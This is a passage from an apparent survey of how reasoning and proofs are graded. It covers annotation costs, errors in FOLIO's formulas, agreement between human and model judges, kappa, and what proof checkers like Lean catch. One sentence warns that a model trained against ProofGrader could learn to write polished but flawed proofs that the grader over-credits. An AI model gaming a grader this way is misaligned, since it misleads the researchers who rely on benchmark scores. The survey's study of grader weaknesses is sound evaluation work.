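Xie and Wang had language models condense such proofs into steps that a programmer can follow. One model writes the steps, others check that nothing important is missing, another removes trivial steps, and a last model makes corrections until Verus accepts the result. For the list program, this added 82 readable lines. Verus's acceptance shows that the steps hold, but whether Z3 reached its result the same way still depends on how the models interpreted the proof.

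The resulting benchmark, VCoT-Bench, has 1,988 tasks in which models must restore missing parts of these proofs for 150 programs. The best of ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 71.6% with a tenth of the blocks missing and 17.2% when it had to write the whole proof. It did much better at restoring the beginning (69.0%) or the end (66.0%) than the middle (46.4%), where a step has to connect what came before with what comes after. Statements about the program's state at one point were harder (39.6%) than statements about loops (68.7%). The models in the study are now a generation or more old, so the differences between tasks are of more interest than the scores themselves.

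The scores include partial credit. An answer with the right meaning but faulty syntax earns half a point, and one with good syntax but the wrong meaning earns a quarter. The condensed proofs contain on average 6.5 times as many lines as the programmers' hints, so Verus could accept many programs with some of those lines missing. Verus therefore checks only the syntax, and GPT-5 mini judges the meaning. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 mini agreed with the researchers' verdicts 92.7% of the time.

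## Reference derivations: what they cost and how often they are wrong

Most of the scores described so far depend on material prepared by hand, such as reference trees, labels on single steps or formal versions of the premises. This material is slow to produce, and two audits from 2026 found many errors in one widely used collection. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer or a sound step.

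### Minutes per step

EntailmentBank gives the clearest figures. Dalvi and colleagues paid for about 600 hours of work and got 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, or roughly 20 minutes a tree and 6 minutes a step. The 600 hours include a second annotator's review, but not time spent compiling the corpus of science facts that supplied many of the leaves.

Logical proofs took about as long to write. For *P-FOLIO*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 1,430 proofs in English for an existing set of logic puzzles and asked the annotators to record their time. Proofs of up to five steps took five minutes on average, and longer ones took an hour. Since 26% of the proofs were longer than five steps, the whole set must have taken about 460 hours, or 19 minutes a proof, not counting any cross-checking. These proofs consist of sentences with named rules, so writing one in Lean could take a very different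 amount of time.

Labelling steps that a model has already written doesn't necessarily take less time than writing a reference derivation. For REVEAL, a set of labelled chains-of-thought, Jacovi and colleagues report that annotation took 5 to 10 minutes per step, and they collected five annotations of each. If the range is for one annotator, each step took 25 to 50 minutes in total. For Hard2Verify, a set of olympiad-level solutions, Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours to label 1,860 steps.

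| Material | Type of work | Time per item | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | writing trees | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| P-FOLIO | writing proofs | 5 minutes if short, 1 hour if long | not recorded |
| REVEAL | labelling prose | varies with length | 5–10 minutes, five times over |
| Hard2Verify | labelling prose | 2.5 hours | 16 minutes |

The cost of a reference derivation seems to depend less on its format than on the difficulty of the problems and the number of people who read each step. A REVEAL annotator took about as long to judge a step as an EntailmentBank annotator took to write one. The hourly cost of annotation also varies. Students built the entailment trees, while 35 of Hard2Verify's 52 annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

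PRM800K, the large set of labelled mathematics solutions, is far bigger than any of these. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 1,085,590 labels, which would take about 18,000 hours even at one minute each, and kept about 800,000. To make better use of the labellers' time, they had them stop at the first wrong step and mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model scored highly. In a smaller experiment, with a model in place of the labellers, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful for training. But it also made the collection unrepresentative, since only 14% of the solutions end in a right answer, so the labels can be used to train a grader but not to estimate how often the model that wrote the solutions reasons well.

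### One-off and recurring costs

Reference derivations only have to be written once. At 20 minutes each, EntailmentBank's 340 test trees took about 110 hours to write, and a program can then compare any number of models' outputs with them with almost no further work. Researchers save less time if they also want to know how many valid trees the program rejected, because people then have to read a sample of each model's output.

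Labels on prose can't be reused for a new model because they apply to particular solutions. Adding a fourth model to Pandit and colleagues' Hard2Verify would take annotators about 200 hours, since they would have to grade its solutions to all 80 problems. Adding three models would take about as long as the whole of EntailmentBank took.

Researchers can avoid this recurring cost by using the labels to train or test an automatic grader. They can also replace the labellers. *MM-PRM* (2025), which describes human step labels as costly, slow and difficult to scale, estimates whether a step is right from how often continuations of it succeed. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers question answering with a search engine, a language model labels each step. The researchers checked 50 traces by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. The labelling model's agreement with a stronger model, measured by kappa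 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the sample, and their label recorded whether a thought added useful information, which is harder to agree on than whether it is valid.

For proof trees, the main one-off work is stating each problem formally, and those statements have to be correct. Nobody has to write a reference proof, because a proof checker doesn't need one, and checking another model's proofs takes very little work.

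### Worlds written by a program

Reference derivations for generated problems, such as those in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, cost almost nothing per item. The program that generates each problem also records each rule it applies, so the derivation is correct unless the program has a bug. The same method can also generate incorrect steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes symbolic chains in which each step lists its supporting facts, rule and conclusion. Some chains contain deliberate errors, so every step can be labelled correct or incorrect without anyone reading it.

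Machine-generated proofs, however, cover a narrow range of language and logic. ProofWriter's proofs have at most five steps, and Yu and colleagues count only six types of inference rule in an extended version of PrOntoQA. P-FOLIO has proofs of up to 20 steps and about 30 types of rule. Its stories are written by people and are about football clubs, haunted houses and trips to Barcelona.

Generated worlds also avoid a step where many errors enter, in which somebody has to find formulas that match a story written by a person. Their English is generated from the formulas, so the two match from the start.

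### Proofs with cited premises and named rules

The puzzles in P-FOLIO come from FOLIO, a popular dataset for testing logical reasoning. Each puzzle has a short story, a conclusion and a label marking the conclusion as true, false or uncertain given the story. FOLIO also gives the story and the conclusion as formulas in first-order logic.

Six students with a background in logic wrote the proofs. For each step they recorded the premises they used (at most two), a new sentence, and the rule that leads to it. One puzzle is about monitors in a lab:

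```
2. All monitors equipped in the lab are cheaper than their original prices.
3. If a monitor is cheaper than its original price, its resolution is 1080p.
5. LG34 is equipped in the lab.
```

D1, from 5 and 2:   LG34 is cheaper than its original price.
                    (universal instantiation)
D2, from D1 and 3:  LG34 has a resolution of 1080p.
                    (universal instantiation)
```

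The format is a compromise between an entailment tree and a proof tree. Each step is an ordinary sentence that cites its premises and names a rule of logic. Annotators could not use proof by contradiction or proof by cases, and they had to confirm any unusual rule with a logic tool before using it. They then checked each other's work in pairs.

Yu and colleagues use the proofs for three tasks. In the first, a model must identify the rule used in a single step. GPT-4 was right on about 55% of steps with common rules and just over 40% of steps with complex ones. Some of these failures could be errors in the reference, because annotators sometimes confused universal instantiation with hypothetical syllogism.

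In the second task, a model gets the premises and conclusion of one step and must judge whether the conclusion is true. GPT-4 got up to 87% right with common rules and 80% with complex ones. Every step comes from a human proof, so the expected answer is always "true", and a model could score 100% by always giving that answer without using the premises.

In the third task, the model writes a whole proof. Only one annotator wrote a proof for each puzzle, although a pilot study had shown that people sometimes find different proofs. Yu and colleagues therefore sample several proofs from a model and count a success if GPT-4 judges that at least one follows the same path as the human proof. GPT-4's own success rate rose from 55.3% with one attempt to 66.9% with twenty. Extra attempts make a match more likely, but a valid proof that follows a different path still doesn't count as a success.

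### Errors in FOLIO's formulas

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, had two reviewers trained in logic compare the formulas in FOLIO's validation set with the English sentences. The reviewers found errors in 117 of the 275 items (42.5%). In 29 items the formula was malformed, for example because a bracket was missing. In the other 88 it was well formed but had a different meaning from the English. The reviewers also corrected 17 of the true, false or uncertain labels.

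The share of individual sentences with a wrong formula is lower than 42.5%, because 73 of the items are whole stories of about six sentences, and one wrong formula makes the whole story count as wrong. If 95% of sentences had correct formulas and errors were independent, about 74% of six-sentence stories would be free of errors. Counting whole stories still makes sense because a proof may need any of the premises.

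The reviewers judged 49 items ambiguous, meaning that a careful translator could defend at least two non-equivalent formulas for the same sentence. In 9% of cases, they initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct and settled the matter by discussion, so the exact counts depend partly on judgement. They found no wrong formulas in 213 exercises from a logic course, which instructors had already validated with an automatic tool.

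### Checking the derivations against their own citations

Ansari and Liza tested whether each step in the P-FOLIO proofs follows from the premises that the annotator cited for it. The steps are written only in English, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini translate each one into a formula, using the symbols already in that puzzle. They instructed it not to correct anything, so that a wrong step would become a wrong formula. They then used the solver Z3 to check whether the cited premises entailed the step. They also tested the cited premises for contradictions, because contradictory premises entail everything.

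They first had to discard more than half of the puzzles:

| Requirement | Puzzles left |
|---|---|
| Has a human-written derivation | 871 |
| Label is "true" or "false" | 868 |
| Formulas can be parsed | 763 |
| Premises, as formulas, support the label | 409 |
| No bracket needs to be added or removed | 386 |

The largest loss is at the fourth line. In 354 of the 763 puzzles with readable formulas (46%), the premises don't entail what they should according to the label. Often the conclusion contains a symbol missing from the premises, or the same thing has two names. For example, if the premises of the Rex puzzle used "Dog" and the conclusion used "Dogs", a solver would treat them as unrelated properties. Simple patterns like these matched 208 of the cases, and the other 146 remain unexplained.

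Brunello and colleagues found a much lower rate of conflict between formulas and labels in the validation set, 18%. One likely reason is that they included puzzles labeled "uncertain". A bad formula usually breaks the chain of inference, so the solver can't prove the conclusion or its negation. This result contradicts a label of "true" or "false" but agrees with "uncertain".

The 386 remaining derivations have 1,514 steps. For 143 steps, o3-mini produced no usable formula, mostly because the puzzle had no symbols for the step's content. Another 66 steps failed before the solver could test them, including 48 that cite an earlier step that doesn't exist. The sample proof in Yu and colleagues' paper has the same fault. It skips from D9 to D11, which cites the missing D10.

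Z3 checked the other 1,305 steps and verified that 1,075 (82%) followed from the cited premises. Of the 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) met every requirement, 173 had at least one step that did not pass, and 11 did not establish the required conclusion.

### Missing citations and real mistakes

Ansari and Liza retested the 230 steps that had failed the solver's test, this time using all of the puzzle's premises, and 191 passed. In most of the failures, then, the claim did follow from the premises, but the annotator had not cited all the ones it needed.

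One puzzle has only two premises. The first is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he was also a member of the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The conclusion is that some German politician was a member of both. In the formulas below, slightly shortened, ∧ means "and" and ∃x means "there is an x such that":

```
P1:  German(schmidt) ∧ Politician(schmidt)
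P2:  Member(schmidt, prussia) ∧ Member(schmidt, reichstag)
C:   ∃x (German(x) ∧ Politician(x)
         ∧ Member(x, prussia) ∧ Member(x, reichstag))

P1 alone does not entail C.
P2 alone does not entail C.
P1 and P2 together entail C.
```

The human derivation has one step, which cites only P2, but P2 doesn't state that Schmidt was German or a politician. The omission is easy to make because "also" in the second sentence refers back to the first, so someone reading the English has both facts in mind. The conclusion is true and the annotator probably understood why, but the recorded derivation is incomplete.

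The other 39 steps did not follow even from the full set of premises. Ansari and Liza examined each one by hand:

| Source of the error | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's reasoning | 21 | A premise denies that a Harry Styles song is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is neither. |
| The translation by o3-mini | 11 | The puzzle's formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a property, but the translation of "Wildfeed is a program" uses it as a name. |
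| FOLIO's own formulas | 7 | The story describes Bob as a businessman, but the formula only makes him a "business person", for which the puzzle has a separate symbol. |

The 21 reasoning errors are 1.6% of the steps the solver tested. The true rate could be higher, because the manual examination covered only these 39 steps. A step that follows from the full premises may still come from muddled reasoning, and some of the untranslated steps may be wrong too.

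Ansari and Liza warn that the 52.3% does not measure how accurately people reason. A derivation could fail because of a missing citation, a numbering slip, a bad translation or a bad formula. The figure also covers only puzzles whose formulas had already passed several tests, so it isn't an estimate for P-FOLIO as a whole.

Some of the passes could also be wrong. Ansari and Liza compared 50 random passed steps with their translations and judged 46 (92%) faithful. With a sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Three of the other four translations made a stronger claim than the English. The step itself is still sound, because if the stronger claim follows, so does the weaker one, but a later step that relies on the stronger claim could pass when it shouldn't. The fourth translation changed the meaning by confusing a property with a name, so its pass may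 be misleading.

### What a faulty reference does to a score

Ansari and Liza did not measure how these faults affect models' scores. But suppose a program scored models' steps on the Schmidt puzzle as in EntailmentBank, where the inputs of each step must match the reference. A model that cited both premises would fail, and one that made the annotator's mistake would pass. A looser comparison, such as asking a judge whether two proofs follow the same path, might well accept both models' proofs.

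Faulty references lower scores and can narrow the gap between models. If a fifth of the references are faulty, and sound derivations match every correct reference but no faulty one, a model that always reasons soundly scores 80%. A model that is sound 90% of the time scores 72%, and one that is sound 60% of the time scores 48%, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. If the weaker model makes the same mistakes as the annotators on a quarter of the faulty references, its score rises to 53% and the gap falls to 19 points.

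Brunello and colleagues observed a similar narrowing when they tested models on translating FOLIO's sentences into formulas. A translation counted as right if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula:

| Model | Original references | Corrected references |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% |

With the original references, the three models scored almost the same. After the corrections, Gemma's lead over GPT-4o mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. Some of the gain may come from an easier task rather than fairer marking, because the models also received corrected lists of symbols to use. The test covers single translations, not derivations, but it is the most direct evidence here of how much reference errors can distort a comparison.

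With proof trees, faulty formulas can make the labelled answer impossible to prove. In 354 of the 763 puzzles, the premises don't support the label, so a proof checker should reject every attempted proof of it. Even a perfect model could therefore prove the expected answer in only 409 puzzles, or 54%. A model that worked from the formulas and answered "uncertain" would often be correct about the formulas but still be marked wrong.

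Reviewing every reference by hand would fix most of this but would add to the cost. Brunello and colleagues suggest having a model review the formulas first, so that people can start with the ones it flags as doubtful or wrong. To get 90% of FOLIO's validation items correct, a simulated reviewer who never makes mistakes had to check about 20% of the items in this order, compared with 76% in random order. This works because the model seldom flagged correct formulas; Gemma flagged only about 3% of them.

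Graders can also rely less on the reference. Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators official solutions but told them that other approaches could be equally valid. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. Both precautions require a grader who can judge an unfamiliar argument, which a program that only compares derivations can't do.

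## How far graders can be trusted

Only a person or a language model can grade an unfamiliar prose argument. Researchers test model judges by comparing their marks with people's, so they first need to know how closely people agree. In recent studies, two people gave the same mark in anywhere from a third of cases to nearly all, depending largely on what they had to decide.

### When two people mark the same proof

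In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 65 solutions to first-year proof exercises from Imperial College London from 0 to 5. Two independent rounds of marking agreed exactly on 32.3% of the solutions and to within one point on 72.3%. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found much closer agreement when two teaching assistants marked each of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The assistants chose the same rubric item for 86.7% of the parts when judging the solution and for 95.3% when judging the writing.

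Part of the difference comes from the number of marks available. Two graders who chose at random would agree a sixth of the time on a scale from 0 to 5, but half the time if they could only pass or fail a proof. A finer scale also shows small differences in strictness. Two graders who give a proof 3 and 4 out of 5 disagree, but both would pass it if the pass mark were 3.

The rubric also affects how consistently experts grade. At Imperial, a "correct approach with significant errors or gaps" earned 3, and a correct solution with minor mistakes earned 4. Two experts can notice the same gap and still disagree about whether it is significant. Gohr and colleagues cite a small earlier study in which four professors marked six proofs, and such judgements caused more variation than overlooked errors did.

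A marking scheme written for one problem settles many of these questions in advance. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an olympiad problem about the roots of a polynomial. It awards 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for showing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all the roots are real. A solution that stops after the counting argument can get at most 3.

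Ma and colleagues used such schemes to build ProofBench, a set of 435 prose proofs by three models. It is separate from Vals AI's Lean test of the same name. Other studies measured how well human graders agree on different material. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026), two experts marked correct solutions into which errors had been planted. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026), a second examiner re-marked some high-school exam answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), people with olympiad experience judged only whether each proof was correct.

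| Material graded twice | Scale | Same mark | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 first-year proofs | 0–5, general descriptions | 32.3% | 72.3% |
| 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors | 0–7, marking scheme | 58% | 85% |
| About 180 olympiad proofs by models | 0–7, marking scheme | not reported | 87.5% |
| 50 high-school exam answers | points for each step | 82% | 100% |
| About 500 competition proofs by models | correct or incorrect | 90.4% | does not apply |

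The table isn't a controlled comparison, because the difficulty of the material and the training of the graders also varied. Even within the five-part question, the teaching assistants' agreement about the solution ranged from 70% on one part to 100% on another.

Dekoninck and colleagues use their 90.4% to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p:

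```
(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,   which gives p ≈ 0.05
```

The graders' estimated error rate of 5% is low, but the estimate assumes that they make mistakes independently. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If both graders overlook a subtle error, they agree, and the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of reliability. The true error rate could therefore be higher.

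### The judge that fails everything

A judge can also reach high agreement without doing any grading. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested model judges on IMO-GradingBench, a public set of 1,000 proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems, each with an expert's mark from 0 to 7. It counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. The experts passed 341 of the proofs, so a judge that fails every proof agrees with them 65.9% of the time.

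Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the judge had passed the same number of proofs at random:

```
kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

One of Grayzel's judges was a panel of three inexpensive open models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) that passed a proof only if all three models did. It passed 310 proofs and agreed with the experts on 87.9% of the full set. By chance, the panel and the experts would both pass a proof 0.341 × 0.310 = 10.6% of the time and both fail it 0.659 × 0.690 = 45.5% of the time, for a total agreement of 56%. Kappa is therefore (0.879 − 0.560) / (1 − 0.560), or about 0.72, compared with 0 for the judge that fails everything.

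Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *REFGRADER* that kappa can be low even when graders seldom disagree, if one mark is so common that the agreement expected by chance is high. It is safest to report both kappa and the raw agreement rate, along with the share of proofs that human graders passed.

Grayzel also compared the inexpensive models with two leading ones on a sample of 200 proofs. Every judge saw a correct reference solution, but not the marking scheme:

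| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | $0.0035 |
| Majority vote of the three open models | 85.5% | 0.673 | $0.0087 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.655 | $0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | $0.0036 |
| Fail everything | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

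At May 2026 prices, grading 1,000 proofs would cost $1.60 with GPT-OSS-120B and $162 with Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better at deciding whether a proof should pass, although in this sample its marks matched the experts' ranking of the proofs a little more closely.

The order of the judges in the table means little. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B four times on the same proofs, its agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. On all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat GPT-OSS-120B by three points. On the prose proofs in ProofBench, Gemma-4-31B went from worst of the three open models to best. A judge that came first in one test may therefore do worse on new material.

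### What wrong verdicts do to a benchmark score

Two judges can agree with people about equally often and still give a model very different scores. Grayzel compared the unanimous rule with a majority vote, which passes a proof if at least two of the three open models do:

| Grader | Proofs passed | False passes | False fails | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 341 | – | – | – | – |
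| Unanimous rule | 310 | 45 | 76 | 87.9% | 0.725 |
| Majority vote | 418 | 107 | 30 | 86.3% | 0.711 |

The difference in agreement is small enough to be due to chance. But if these 1,000 proofs were a benchmark, the score would be 31.0% under the unanimous rule and 41.8% under majority vote, compared with 34.1% from the experts. Changing only the rule moves the score by almost eleven points, more than the gap between many competing models.

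How far a judge distorts a score also depends on how good the model is. Let s be the true share of sound proofs, f the share of sound proofs that the judge fails, and p the share of flawed proofs that it passes. Then:

```
reported score = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × p
```

The unanimous rule failed 76 of the 341 sound proofs (f = 22.3%) and passed 45 of the 659 flawed ones (p = 6.8%). For majority vote, f is 8.8% and p is 16.2%. If these rates stayed the same for every model, the scores would be:

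| True share of sound proofs | Unanimous rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| 34.1% | 31.0% | 41.8% |
| 80% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Majority vote more than doubles the weak model's score because almost all of its proofs are flawed, which gives the judge many chances to pass one by mistake. The unanimous rule lowers the strong model's score by more than 16 points because it rejects so many sound proofs. Under both rules, the real gap of 70 points between the two models shrinks to about 50.

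If the judge errs at the same rate on each model's work, it still ranks the models in the right order. Suppose instead that two models each produce sound proofs half the time, and the judge fails 10% of the sound proofs from each. If it passes 10% of the first model's flawed proofs and 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincingly, the models score 50% and 57.5%. The second model then leads by 7.5 points, even though both are equally accurate.

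With estimates of f and p, a researcher can undo the distortion by solving the formula for s:

```
s = (reported score − p) / (1 − f − p)
```

For majority vote, this gives (0.418 − 0.162) / (1 − 0.088 − 0.162), or about 34%, as it should. For a new benchmark, people would have to grade a sample of proofs written by the same models on the same kind of problem, since error rates measured on other material could make the score less accurate.

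Some of the false passes come from the marking scale. Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the unanimous rule wrongly passed, 32 had received a 4 or 5 from the experts. For these mostly correct proofs, the nearest marks a judge could give were 1 and 6, and 6 was a pass.

Other disagreements between the experts and the panel may be matters of opinion. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier marks. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its decisions often depended on a single question, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The near-even split suggests that many of the disputes were close calls, though another model's grades don't show that the experts were wrong.

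### University mathematics and canceling errors

Model judges have done worse on university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected proofs from five models for each of 272 problems, which covered ten subjects at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs, spending more than 1,000 hours in total, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Wherever possible, two experts graded each proof and a third settled disagreements. The scale ran from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

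A model judge's pass rate can be close to the experts' even when its verdicts on individual proofs are unreliable. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven model judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest, with 72.2%, partly because its errors offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs, which added 12.8 points to its pass rate, and failed 12.3% of the sound ones, which subtracted 8.3. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the best judge overall, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

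The errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's marks were about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalized proofs for omitting steps that specialists take for granted. A difference between a model's scores in the two subjects could therefore reflect the judge's errors more than the model's ability.

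Gonzalez and colleagues also conclude that more detailed instructions have little effect on a judge. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without proof, and its correlation with the experts' grades barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had graded by the original rubric, so even a judge that followed the new one perfectly might not have matched their grades more closely. The result suggests that the judge largely failed to apply the new rules, but it doesn't show that better rubrics are useless.

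These false-pass rates are far higher than those of Grayzel's panels. Several differences between the tests could explain this. QEDBench covers university subjects instead of olympiad problems, and its judges had to give a score before explaining it. They also had a rubric, while Grayzel's judges had a reference solution.

### What a reference solution adds

Direct tests of reference solutions give mixed results. Dekoninck and colleagues had models judge 292 competition proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between people. GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have reached by marking every proof incorrect. Giving the models a reference solution made little difference. Agreement rose by 2.8 points for OpenAI's o3 and fell by 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither change was clearly distinguishable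 from chance.

Ma and colleagues found a large effect when the judge had to give a mark from 0 to 7. The table shows how far o3's marks were from the experts', in points:

| What o3 saw besides the problem and the proof | Average error | Average over-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflict. A judge needs to find only one serious error to fail a proof, but partial credit depends on how much of a complete proof is present, which is hard to assess without one for comparison. Without either document, o3 overscored proofs that deserved between 0 and 2 points by an average of 1.7 points.

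Mahdavi and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recognized complete solutions well but over-scored weak ones. Without a reference solution, it came within one point of the human mark on 31.7% of solutions to recent olympiad problems. Giving every solution the most common mark would have come that close on 56%. To correct this, they had the model find the reference solution closest to the student's approach, divide it into main steps and allocate the 7 points among them before marking. This brought its marks closer to the human ones.

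A marking scheme helps a model judge partly because the human graders used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its accuracy fell, even though the experts had not followed the original rigidly. A judge given the experts' scheme therefore has an advantage it would lack on a new problem.

The best configuration, called ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Its average error is 0.93 points. It gives too much credit to polished but flawed proofs, especially those that follow the structure of the marking scheme or use sophisticated methods to support a false central claim. It also sometimes treats a fatal error as a small gap in the justification. These failures are a problem for a benchmark because a model trained to score well could learn to write such proofs. ProofGrader can also be too harsh, for instance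 by deducting points twice for one flaw.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders in October 2026, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Ospanov's team improved on ProofGrader by having a model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. The model then repeatedly rates how fair each defence is, concentrating on the marks that look most promising.

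### Judges that complete the proof themselves

Without a reference, a judge has to work out whether each claim is true, and it may end up doing part of the writer's work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs, including IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs that a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects, so a judge that rejects every proof scores 50%. The models scored between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

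The smaller models' main fault was accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument word for word and approved it. Other times they identified a missing justification, invented one, and passed the proof as if the writer had supplied it. Naik and colleagues made use of this tendency with a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial.

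The prompt had a large effect on every model. Asking for a strict step-by-step check nearly eliminated false passes for most models but made them reject many sound proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by as much as 27 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking one step at a time can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. The models also gave different verdicts when the same prompt was repeated. Over three runs, the smaller models gave three matching verdicts up to 25 percentage points less often than the leading ones.

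Combining prompts reduced both problems. In the final method, a model judges each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts it if at least eight verdicts are favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the leading models. The smaller models evidently could detect most of the errors but didn't do so reliably.

Mao and colleagues found that judges also give credit for missing work in real exams. They collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 problems and gave four model judges the problem, a reference answer and the rubric. The best judge gave the same mark as the human examiner on 37.9% of the answers and was wrong by two points or more on 26.3%. The two human examiners never differed by that much in the check on 50 answers described above.

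Gemini 3 Pro's scores were off by at least two points on 64 answers. Of these, 26 involved calculation errors, where it often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual notation.

Other judges have been too strict. OpenAI's o3-mini, the model judge in the study by Mahinpei and colleagues, often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the teaching assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and for using a different method from the instructor's. On the last part of the question, the two assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the judge agreed with each of them only 33% of the time.

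A judge's own mathematical mistakes can lead it to reject a sound proof. Gohr and colleagues wrote a short proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. There are infinitely many primes, so at least one of these two groups is infinite. Adding 5 to each prime in the first group, or 7 to each in the second, gives a multiple of 6. GPT-4.1 marked the proof as having serious gaps. It recommended using primes that leave a remainder of 3 and claimed there were infinitely many, but the only one is 3. Two stronger models, o4-mini and GPT-5, accepted the proof.

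A judge's error rate also depends on who wrote the work. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark as the examiner on 67.6% of model-written solutions to the problems in RealMath-Eval, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, found the opposite. Measured against a single expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini was reliable enough to replace a human reviewer on human-written solutions but not on model-written ones. A judge tested on one kind of writer therefore needs a new test before it grades another.

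### Which errors a proof checker removes

A proof checker such as Lean eliminates most of these problems. It rejects any invalid step, however elegant the writing, and it gives the same result every time without needing a prompt. Nobody has to judge how serious a gap is, because a proof fails if it has any gap that the permitted rules and automatic tools can't close. Vals AI's Lean benchmark therefore doesn't need kappa or a panel of judges to establish whether a submitted proof is valid.

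A checker can still accept a correct proof of a wrongly stated problem, and for some exercises, writing the formal statement is much of the work. Gohr and colleagues give the example of geometry questions posed as everyday situations, which the student must first turn into mathematical problems. A checker that receives the finished formula can't grade that step.

Under a pass-or-fail rule like Vals AI's, a proof missing one lemma scores the same as a nonsensical one, although a human grader might give the first 5 out of 7 and the second 0. On hard benchmarks, where few proofs are complete, the rule discards most of the information about how close each model came to a complete proof.

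People grade some qualities of a proof that are unrelated to its validity. For example, the multiples of 6 can be found by elementary means or with Dirichlet's theorem, a much deeper result about primes. A checker with that theorem in its library would accept either solution. Gohr and colleagues consider the second inadmissible in a first course on number theory, because the theorem is far beyond what the students have learned. A checker would also accept a proof that is needlessly long.

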